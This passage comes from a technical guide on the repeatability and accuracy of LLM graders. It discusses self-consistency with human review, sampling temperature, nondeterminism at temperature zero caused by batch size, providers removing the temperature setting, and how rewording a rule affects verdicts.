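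Repeated runs are more useful for finding items that a person should check. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, using coursework from 46 students in a programming course, covering 130 questions. Each answer could receive 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 point. Three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B, scored every answer 20 times.

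Their method, SURE, takes the most common score from the 20 runs. It measures certainty as the share of runs that gave that score, which equals one minus the flip rate. If the share is below 0.7, a person grades the answer. The researchers chose this threshold on the first assignment by balancing missed errors against unnecessary checks, then applied it to the other four. They simulated human review by replacing each flagged score with a score from one of four people who had already graded the work.

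Low certainty was a useful warning sign on the first assignment, where most correct scores were unanimous and incorrect ones were spread over lower levels of certainty. One run of GPT-4.1-nano gave about 7% of students a grade within the human graders' range for that assignment. With SURE, the share rose to about 61%, and the largest deviation from the range fell from 1.9 to 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. The SURE figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same assignment.

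On the other four assignments, SURE improved accuracy and cut the time people would have spent grading by 40–90%. Combining the three models worked most consistently, with 70–90% of grades falling within the human range. Majority voting without human review reduced the models' tendency to give too few points but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if much of the error was systematic.

A developer can adapt this method to a pass-or-fail rule by running the grader five times on each reply and sending every split result to a person. The two-tablet reply, which has a 70% chance of passing each run, would produce a split 83% of the time, so a person would usually see it. A rule-breaking reply that passes in 90% of runs would produce a split only 41% of the time, and one that always passes would never produce a split. If the verdicts serve as rewards, the policy would receive an undeserved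 reward every time it wrote a rule-breaking reply that always passes.

Korthals and colleagues count these confident mistakes as undetected errors. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 performed well enough that they suggest large reasoning models might not need human review. But repeated runs can't establish that review is unnecessary for a new rule, so people need to label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones.

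## How does sampling temperature change a verdict?

Lowering the temperature usually makes a grader repeat its verdicts more often, but it has little effect on how many of them are right. If the verdict is the first thing the grader writes, a short formula gives the size of the effect. If the grader reasons first, temperature also affects the reasoning, which can change the most common verdict.

### When the verdict comes first

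Before it picks a token, a language model gives every option a score, called a logit. The software divides each score by the temperature $T$ and converts the results to probabilities. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the probability of a verdict $i$ with score $a_i$ as

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

The sum covers all possible verdicts, so the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and one above 1 narrows them. Software handles a temperature of zero separately, through greedy decoding, because the scores can't be divided by zero.

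If there are only two verdicts, the odds of "pass" at temperature $T$ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. Suppose a grader passes the two-tablet reply with probability 0.70 at temperature 1, so the odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. At temperature 0.5, the odds are 2.33² = 5.44, so the probability of a pass is 5.44/6.44 = 0.845.

| Temperature | Chance of "pass" | Chance that two runs agree |
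|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 52% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 96.7% | 94% |
| Near 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so "pass" is the most probable verdict at every temperature. The reference label for this reply is "fail", so the error rate rises from 70% towards 100% as the temperature falls. If the label were "pass", the error rate would fall from 30% towards zero. One greedy decoding call therefore gives the same verdict as a majority vote over a very large number of runs at temperature 1.

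When a verdict is close, a low temperature leaves more variation than temperature zero. If a grader passes a reply 55% of the time at temperature 1, it fails that reply about 12% of the time at temperature 0.1, and two runs at that lower temperature disagree 21% of the time.

Another common setting, top-p, can also make verdicts more repeatable. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 95%. If "pass" has a probability of 96%, the grader can never return "fail", even at temperature 1. Two developers who use the same model at the same temperature can therefore measure different flip rates if their top-p settings differ.

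### When the grader reasons first

If a grader writes an explanation $r$ before its verdict, the overall chance of a pass is a sum over all the explanations it could write:

$$P_T(\text{pass}) = \sum_r P_T(r)\,P_T(\text{pass}\mid r)$$

Temperature changes both parts of this sum, the probability of each explanation and the probability of each verdict given that explanation. As a result, the most likely verdict at one temperature may not be the most likely at another.

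For example, suppose a grader can open its explanation of the two-tablet reply in three ways, and each opening determines the verdict. Here is how often it would use each one.

| Opening | Verdict | $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=0.25$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two tablets by 20 mg | Pass | 40% | 47% | 61% | 100% |
| Looks for a stated daily figure | Fail | 30% | 26% | 19% | 0% |
| Notes that tablet strengths vary | Fail | 30% | 26% | 19% | 0% |

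At temperature 1 the grader returns "fail", the correct verdict, 60% of the time, so a majority vote would tend to be correct. But the most probable opening leads to "pass", so greedy decoding (temperature zero) always returns "pass", and voting over repeated runs doesn't change that. Greedy decoding can just as easily be right and the majority vote wrong, if the most probable opening leads to the correct verdict and several less probable ones share a mistake. A real explanation contains hundreds of such choices, and taking the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable explanation overall.

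Some indirect evidence suggests that temperature matters in practice. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested a grader that picks the best of four responses. With one call, its accuracy was 71–73% at every temperature from 0 to 1. With the scores from eight calls averaged, accuracy was 77.1% at temperature 0 and 81.5% at temperature 1. The more varied calls at temperature 1 gave a more accurate average, even though they were no more accurate individually. Part of the gain may come from averaging itself, which can separate responses that tie on a single call but would not help a pass-or-fail verdict in that way.

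### Six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0

Li and colleagues tested these effects across a wide range of temperatures. They used 350 questions from MT-Bench and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with answers from two models, and the grader had to pick the better one or declare a tie. The MT-Bench questions had human labels. MMLU-Pro has no human judgments of which answer is better, so GPT-5.4 supplied those labels after being shown the correct option.

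The two main graders were the open-weight models Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared the two answers directly, compared them with the help of a reference answer, or scored each one separately from 1 to 10. Each of these three formats had two prompts, one for the verdict alone and one for a brief explanation followed by the verdict. The researchers ran every combination ten times at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, for a total of 180,000 calls per grader.

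The next table shows the published results averaged over the three formats and two question sets. "Consistency" is the share of successive runs that gave the same verdict, and "unreadable" is the share of outputs that a program could not extract a verdict from. Each cell gives the figures for temperatures 0.01, 1 and 3, in that order.

| Grader and prompt | Agreement with labels | Consistency | Unreadable |
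|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, verdict only | 61%, 60%, 57% | 95%, 89%, 74% | 0%, 0%, 9% |
| Qwen, explanation first | 59%, 58%, 48% | 90%, 83%, 60% | 11%, 13%, 36% |
| Gemma, verdict only | 59%, 58%, 57% | 99%, 94%, 83% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma, explanation first | 58%, 57%, 55% | 96%, 88%, 70% | 0%, 0%, 7% |

Agreement barely changed at temperatures between 0.01 and 1, the range most developers use. On MT-Bench it changed by at most 2 percentage points in any setup. The largest change on MMLU-Pro was a 6-point drop, for Qwen scoring answers separately without an explanation. But consistency fell by 6 to 8 points on average, and by more when the grader scored each answer separately, where a one-point change in either score can turn a win into a tie.

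Asking for an explanation lowered consistency at every temperature, as one would expect if different explanations lead to different verdicts. It also made the output harder to read. In Qwen's worst setup, almost half of its outputs were unreadable at temperature 3. Its explanations already made 25% of outputs unreadable at 0.01 when it compared MMLU-Pro answers directly, so high temperature was not the only cause. The paper's formula for agreement counts an unreadable output as a mismatch, and Li and colleagues consider such outputs an important reason for the drop in agreement at high temperatures. A developer who treats unreadable outputs as fails would see the false-negative rate rise for a reason unrelated to the rule.

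The paper also reports correlations of −0.82 to −0.93 between temperature and agreement. These measure how steadily agreement falls as temperature rises, not how far it falls. The paper estimates that, compared with lower temperatures, temperatures of 1.5 and above reduce agreement by 1 to 3 points and consistency by 10 to 16 points, depending on the format.

Li and colleagues found that average agreement did not rise with temperature for either main grader. They still recommend a high temperature when a grader has to reason deeply, with a second model at a low temperature to repair the formatting. Their recommendation is based on a handful of examples in which explanations at high temperatures considered more aspects of the answers. The proposal might still work if a developer combines several runs, which the experiment did not test.

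### Temperature and reasoning on written criteria

Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a criterion. The closest test for written rules is in *LIFESEARCH*. Wang and colleagues compared 11 combinations of model, reasoning effort and temperature on the 402 criteria their experts had labelled, running each combination three times on the same reports. These are eight of the 11.

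| Grader | Reasoning | Temperature | Accuracy | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 0 | 84.25% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 84.00% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0 | 83.50% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 82.42% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 75.62% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | Default | 81.43% | 91.3% |
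| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 81.43% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 0 | 78.61% | 97.0% |

Only two pairs of rows isolate the effect of temperature. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning, temperature zero raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 94.5% to 98.0%, so about 8 criteria had unstable verdicts instead of 22. Accuracy fell from 84.00% to 83.50%, or two criteria per run. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, unanimity rose by 3.5 points and accuracy did not change.

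Gemini 3.1 Pro still got about 65 of the 402 criteria wrong in a typical run at either temperature. It therefore repeated most of its errors across runs, and no temperature setting would remove them. Majority voting over the three runs added at most 0.42 points for any of the 11 combinations, including those at the default temperature. This is much less than the gain from averaging eight calls in the four-response test, perhaps because explanations are less likely to lead to different conclusions when a criterion is clear.

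Reasoning affected accuracy more than temperature did. With the temperature fixed at zero, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right on 78.61% of criteria without reasoning, 80.10% with low effort and 81.43% with high effort, but it was less repeatable with reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was both the most repeatable and the least accurate of the 11 combinations.

Wang and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort at temperature zero, which had the highest accuracy. It beat the same model with high effort at the default temperature by one criterion per run, which is little reason to prefer it on accuracy. But it was clearly more repeatable, and low effort normally costs less.

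Reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. When the grader had no correct solution to refer to, asking it to reason step by step at temperature zero cut its average error from 0.185 to 0.108 of the marks available. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which always reasons first and does not accept a temperature setting, did about as well, at 0.103. But when the researchers supplied a correct solution, DeepSeek-Reasoner's error was 0.125, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.112 without reasoning.

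### Why studies disagree about temperature

Some papers describe temperature as a serious problem for graders. Norman and colleagues, summarizing earlier repeat tests, report that graders gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In the experiment with closely matched answers, Yagubyan found that setting the temperature to 0 cut the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

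Other studies find that temperature hardly matters. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a grader's preference between two answers changed when the answers swapped places. For Qwen3-4B on a set of difficult comparisons, the rate stayed between 37.8% and 37.9% at all five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Yeadon and colleagues concluded that temperature was not a meaningful source of variance in marking structured questions, because the average error when the grader had no model solution stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

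Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Suppose a grader judges 100 replies and is always right on 90. The other ten are close calls. At temperature 1, it gives the correct verdict 70% of the time on six of these and 30% of the time on the other four.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the ten close replies | 5.4 on average | 6 |
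| Agreement rate on all 100 | 95.4% | 96% |
| Verdicts that differ between two runs | About 4 | 0 |

The agreement rate changes by less than one point because the gains on six replies nearly cancel the losses on four. Temperature would look harmless in a study that reports only this rate. But someone whose reply is one of the ten could get a different result on a second attempt, which would show up in a study of individual verdicts.

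A single experiment can show both patterns. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) generated 30 replies at three intended levels of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery of or deference to the user. A grader then scored each reply for sycophancy five times at each temperature.

| Temperature | Average spread of a reply's five scores | Median spread | Rank correlation with the intended level |
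|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.881 |

The spread, measured as a standard deviation, grew about fifteenfold, while the rank correlation stayed near 0.88. The correlation was less sensitive to noise than a single verdict because averaging the five scores removed much of the noise, and the three levels were far enough apart that a change of a point or so rarely altered the order. The result supports using such a grader to rank groups of replies at any of these temperatures, but not using one score at temperature 1 to decide whether a particular reply is acceptable.

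The median also shows that at least half of the replies got the same score in all five runs at temperature 0.5, so the average spread of 0.59 came from the rest. As the formula predicts, raising the temperature mainly affects items on which the grader was already close to undecided.

### Differences between graders and tasks

Temperature sometimes has little effect on individual verdicts as well as on averages. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 89–93% of answers the same mark in all five runs at temperature 0, and 91–97% at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8. Most of these questions were worth one or two marks and had a definite answer. If a grader assigns a probability of 99.9% to the right mark, sampling at 0.8 will almost never select a different mark.

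The same model was far less repeatable on essays, even at temperature zero. It graded 60 scripts of five short essays six times each, and no script received the same total every time. A script's total typically varied by about 3 marks out of 100, and at most by 15. The researchers did not repeat the essay test at higher temperatures, so it doesn't show how much more the totals would vary. But the difference in repeatability between essays and structured questions at temperature zero was much larger than any effect of temperature on the structured questions.

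Graders also respond differently to the same change in temperature. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), four models scored 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Each model reasoned before scoring and scored every message three times at each of five temperatures. The spread in each model's scores for how well a message described the change, out of 4, was as follows.

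| Grader | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable at temperature zero and became less repeatable as the temperature rose. GPT-4's verdicts varied by about the same amount at every temperature tested. Even at zero, they varied more than Qwen2.5's did at 1.

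In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) found similar differences among five commercial models that scored a company chatbot's answers ten times each. Average scores were much the same at temperatures 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 almost eliminated the variation between runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and noticeably reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed it for the two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores even varied more at 0. A temperature setting that stabilized one grader may therefore not stabilize its replacement.

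### Choosing a temperature

For a single pass-or-fail verdict on an explicit criterion, a temperature at or near zero is a reasonable starting point, because the *LIFESEARCH* results suggest that it improves repeatability with little or no loss of accuracy. If the grader reasons before giving its verdict, the evaluator should measure error rates at the temperature the grader will use. Error rates measured at temperature 1 may not hold at zero, since greedy decoding can favour an explanation that leads to a less common verdict. A developer who plans to combine several runs has more reason to keep the temperature higher, because near-identical runs add almost no information.

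Temperature zero also hides which verdicts were close, which matters if a developer sends split results to a person. Over five runs, the chance that the two-tablet reply produces a split falls from 83% at temperature 1 to 57% at 0.5. Under perfect greedy decoding the chance is zero, because the grader passes the reply in every run. A developer can take the official verdict at temperature zero and run the grader a few more times at temperature 1, at least on a sample, to find the replies that a person should read. If the verdict is the first token and the provider reports token probabilities, a single call is enough, because a 70% probability of "pass" shows that the reply is a close call.

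## Why can verdicts change at temperature zero?

Some graders change their verdicts on identical input even at temperature zero, as GPT-4 did when it scored commit messages. Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary, usually because the software that runs the model adds the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounded total.

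### How the order of addition changes a result

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. With rounded numbers, then,

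$$(a+b)+c \neq a+(b+c)$$

A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it generates, and the order of addition can change the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

A server that receives the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, will return the same outputs, even though a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once. Many engineers have blamed this parallelism for the changing order of addition, which could differ on every run if it depended on which core finished first. In the operations that a model normally uses to generate text, the order doesn't depend on that. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

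### Why other people's requests matter

To use its GPUs efficiently, a shared server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch. A user controls only one of these requests, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.

GPU kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one request's sum between several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

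*CoRun* (2026) formally defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where the request sits in it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by making every kernel add numbers in the same order at every batch size. For example, attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, sometimes has to split a long sum into groups. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might use four groups of 250 at one batch size and a different number of groups at another. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of a fixed size, such as 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232.

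### From a rounding difference to a different verdict

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so a rounding difference matters only if it changes which token comes first. Suppose a grader gives its verdict immediately and would pass the two-tablet reply 70% of the time at temperature 1. The logit for "pass" is then 0.85 higher than for "fail". Rounding will rarely close a gap that wide, so the verdict should be stable at temperature zero. If the chance of a pass were 50.5%, the gap would be only 0.02, and the rounding differences caused by a change in batch size could reverse the verdict.

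A grader that writes an explanation before its verdict has more chances to diverge between runs, because any token in the explanation can have an alternative that is almost as probable. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing between two runs, a one-token verdict would change 0.1% of the time, but a 300-token explanation would diverge somewhere 26% of the time. After the first difference, the model is continuing a different text, so more differences follow. Two openings of the explanation might be almost equally probable but lead to different verdicts on the two-tablet reply. In that case, the number of other people using the server can determine which verdict the grader gives.

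Thinking Machines Lab showed this divergence by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were 1,000 tokens long and came in 80 distinct versions, the most common appearing 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the variation on this server.

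Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment shows how easily wording diverges, not how often a judgment changes. If these texts had been gradings with the verdict in the first 102 tokens, every run would have given the same verdict.

### Hosted models set to be deterministic

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured changes in both wording and answers. They ran five hosted models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten runs matched when the prompt included a few worked examples.

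| Questions | GPT-4o: same text | GPT-4o: same answer | Llama 3 70B: same text | Llama 3 70B: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 64.0% | 98.4% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 69.5% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Outputs that differed in wording often gave the same answer, especially on the easy questions about directions. On the harder subjects, many answers changed too. Longer outputs were less stable, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge.

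On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The paper also reports a gap of up to 70 points between two scores that each combine all ten runs. The higher score counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the lower score counts it as right only if every run did.

Atil and colleagues did not control the servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its results were deterministic, whereas the hosted version had given the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions. This suggests that the instability came from how the provider served the model. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was also more stable than the standard one. They attribute this to the fine-tuned model not being shared with other customers,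 but this evidence is weaker because fine-tuning could also have made the model more certain of its answers.

All five models are now old, and answering a mathematics question is harder than checking an explicit criterion. On the explicit criteria in *LIFESEARCH*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts rarely changed at temperature zero. Commercial services may also have causes of variation besides batch size. Results can differ between GPU models and software versions, so a provider that runs requests on several kinds of machine could introduce variation that batch-invariant kernels would not remove.

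### A safety test that left the temperature unset

Some variation that looks like a numerical problem is actually unintended sampling. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety test suite from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute. The suite called its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about half the time, which is as unrepeatable as a pass-or-fail verdict can be. A developer who ran the suite only once would have seen no sign of this instability.

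It is easy to leave a grader's temperature unset. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, ran its main grader at temperature zero. According to the paper's list of settings, its second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at the default of 1.0 because the researchers had not set a temperature.

Tamba also tested whether setting the temperature to zero stops verdicts from changing, using 690 calls to models from two providers under five sampling configurations. Doing so reduced the number of flips but did not eliminate them. Even with top-k set to 1, which leaves only the most probable token to choose from, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items changed between runs. Since this setting rules out random sampling, numerical differences are the most likely explanation, although nobody can confirm this without access to the providers'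 servers.

The result means that an evaluator can't assume a close verdict will repeat at temperature zero. It doesn't mean that a seventh of all verdicts are unstable, because the seven items were borderline. Tamba recommends that test suites report how often the grader disagrees with itself alongside the scores. This would reveal both an unset temperature and any instability that remains after someone sets it.

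### Providers are withdrawing the setting

Evaluators can no longer set the temperature on many of the newest commercial models. The table combines the rules from Google's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Migration guide* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

| Models | What happens if a developer sets a temperature | Remaining control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores it | Thinking level |
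| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | Any value except the default returns an error | Effort level |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Effort level, but reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning off | Effort level, including "none" |

Google is applying the change to all future Gemini models and plans to return an error in later generations. The withdrawal began before 2026. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message showing that a temperature of 0.2 is not supported and only the default of 1 is allowed.

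An ignored temperature setting can lead to a false report because, unlike an error, it doesn't alert the evaluator. An evaluator who requests zero from Gemini 3.6 Flash will get verdicts sampled at the default temperature, which is 1.0 according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and may publish them as temperature-zero results. The same can happen with Claude Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that the request will succeed but the temperature will have no effect.

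OpenAI's restriction also covers token probabilities. When a GPT-6 model reasons, an evaluator can't look up the probability of "pass" to see whether the verdict was close, and has to run the grader several times instead.

Losing the temperature-zero setting probably has only a modest effect when the criteria are explicit. Anthropic says the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. In *LIFESEARCH*, temperature zero stabilized only a small share of verdicts and barely changed accuracy. Google advises developers who want more deterministic output to give the model explicit rules. The model still samples its output, but a clearer rule can make one verdict much more probable than the other, so the verdict is less likely to change between runs.

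### Running an open-weight grader repeatably

Evaluators who need exact repeatability can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where they can still set the temperature to zero. The two most widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, both offer batch-invariant computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the method from Thinking Machines Lab. With a fixed seed, even runs at temperature 1 can be repeatable, because the software makes the same pseudo-random draws from the same probabilities. The evaluator also has to keep the GPU model and software versions the same, since batch-invariant kernels only protect against changes in the batch.

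Batch-invariant inference is slower. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B on one GPU in 26 seconds with standard vLLM. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the slowdown also affects other users of a shared server. One request that needed deterministic output forced its whole batch through the slower kernels, which reduced throughput by 56%. This may help explain why commercial providers rarely offer the option.

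Newer methods add much less overhead. *CoRun* and *BlockLock* (2026) leave most of the fast kernels unchanged and keep the batch shape constant, for example by filling empty places with padding, so the order of addition stays the same. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead holds constant the few values that the software reads from the batch when it chooses a kernel.

| Method | Time compared with standard serving | Measured by |
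|---|---|---|
| Original batch-invariant kernels | 2.1 times, later 1.6 times | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant kernels | More than 2 times | *BlockLock* |
| Constant batch shape | 1.05 to 1.07 times | *BlockLock* |
| Fixed kernel selection | 1.04 to 1.17 times | Xin and colleagues |

The tests used different models and workloads, so the small difference between the last two rows doesn't show which method is faster. Both are fast enough that speed is no longer a strong objection for someone who runs their own grader.

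Developers also want exact arithmetic for reinforcement learning. One program usually generates the policy's replies and another updates the policy, and rounding can make the two assign different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this mismatch. Training went smoothly when they corrected for it statistically or made the two programs' results identical. Xin and colleagues also found that a training run collapsed with standard software but stayed stable with matching arithmetic. This problem concerns the policy's probabilities, so it would arise even with a perfect grader.

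### What evaluators can control on a hosted model

An evaluator who uses a hosted grader can't fix the batch size, but can prevent larger changes, most simply by naming an exact model version. OpenAI lists some models under both a general name, such as gpt-4o, and dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A general name leaves the choice of model to the provider. For example, OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family.

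A model name without a date can still refer to a fixed version. Anthropic, for example, describes claude-opus-5 as a fixed model ID. But even a fixed version will eventually be retired. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives April 16, 2027, one year after the model's launch, as its earliest retirement date on Amazon's cloud service.

Evaluators should also set the reasoning effort explicitly, because defaults change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that names no effort level runs at medium on Opus 5.5, whereas it ran at high on Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. Changing only the model name could therefore change how much the grader reasons before each verdict. Because this can affect accuracy, evaluators should repeat the labelled test after such an upgrade.

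The verdicts themselves are the most dependable record. An evaluator can store each one with the graded text, the full prompt, any explanation the model returned, the model version, the settings and the date. Others can then recalculate the agreement rate or investigate a disputed verdict after the provider has retired the model. Stored verdicts also keep a reward fixed if a training run restarts from an earlier point. But they don't show whether the grader would return the same verdict again, so the evaluator still needs repeated runs to measure the flip rate.

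### Exact repetition and correct verdicts

Being able to replay a verdict helps an evaluator find out why it changed. If the evaluator edits one clause of a rule and reruns a batch-invariant grader, the edit must have caused any change in the verdicts, because server load can no longer affect them.

However, a verdict that repeats exactly can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found graders that were highly repeatable but inaccurate. Exact repetition can also hide a close call, because a verdict that never flips on such a server could still reverse on a new GPU or with an extra space in the prompt.

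## How much do the wording of the rule and the prompt change verdicts?

Adding a space to the prompt, paraphrasing the rule, or reordering the criteria shouldn't change a verdict. A new threshold or a deleted exception changes the rule itself, so some verdicts should change. Evaluators need to test a grader on both kinds of edit. In the available studies, rewording mostly affects close verdicts and scores on rating scales, and stating the rule more fully can improve accuracy by several points. Most other prompt techniques help some graders and hurt others.

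### Edits to the dose rule

The original rule is "The reply must state the maximum daily dose as a number with a unit."

| Edit | Reply | Correct verdict before | Correct verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "must state" with "has to give" | "Take no more than 40 mg in a day." | Pass | Pass |
| Rename the verdicts "met" and "not met" | "Follow the directions on the pack." | Fail | Not met |
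| Delete "with a unit" | "Take no more than 40 in a day." | Fail | Pass |
| Replace "daily" with "single" | "Take no more than 40 mg in a day." | Pass | Fail |
| Delete an exception for questions about children | "Ask a doctor before giving this to a child." | Pass | Fail |

Rewording the rule and renaming the verdicts test stability, while the other three edits test whether the grader uses the rule. A grader that passes any reply resembling good medical advice would do well on the stability tests, but its verdicts would also stay the same when an edit changed "daily" to "single". A grader that answered at random would change half of its verdicts after any edit, so a high rate of change is weak evidence that the grader uses the rule unless it is also stable.

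### Subtracting run-to-run flips

If an evaluator runs a grader once under each of two wordings, some verdicts will differ only because the grader can give different verdicts on the same input. To separate this variation from the effect of wording, the evaluator can write several paraphrases and run each one several times on the same replies. With five wordings, five repeats and 200 replies, this takes 5,000 calls.

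Suppose a reply passes with probability $p_A$ under wording A and $p_B$ under wording B. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability $p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)$. Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability $2p_A(1-p_A)$ or $2p_B(1-p_B)$. Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

$$(p_A-p_B)^2$$

which is zero if the wording makes no difference. As an invented example, let wording A be the original rule and wording B be "The reply must give the maximum daily dose as a figure with a unit."

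| Reply | Passes under A | Passes under B | Same wording, runs disagree | Different wording, runs disagree | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take no more than 40 mg in a day." | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| The two-tablet reply | 70% | 90% | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| "Take no more than forty milligrams in a day." | 95% | 20% | 21% | 77% | 56 points |

With one run per wording, the verdict on the two-tablet reply would change about a third of the time. Nearly all of that is noise, though the evaluator might attribute it to the paraphrase. The wording does matter for "forty milligrams", because "figure" can mean a number written in digits. Either wording B is not a faithful paraphrase, or the rule needs to specify whether a number in words is acceptable.

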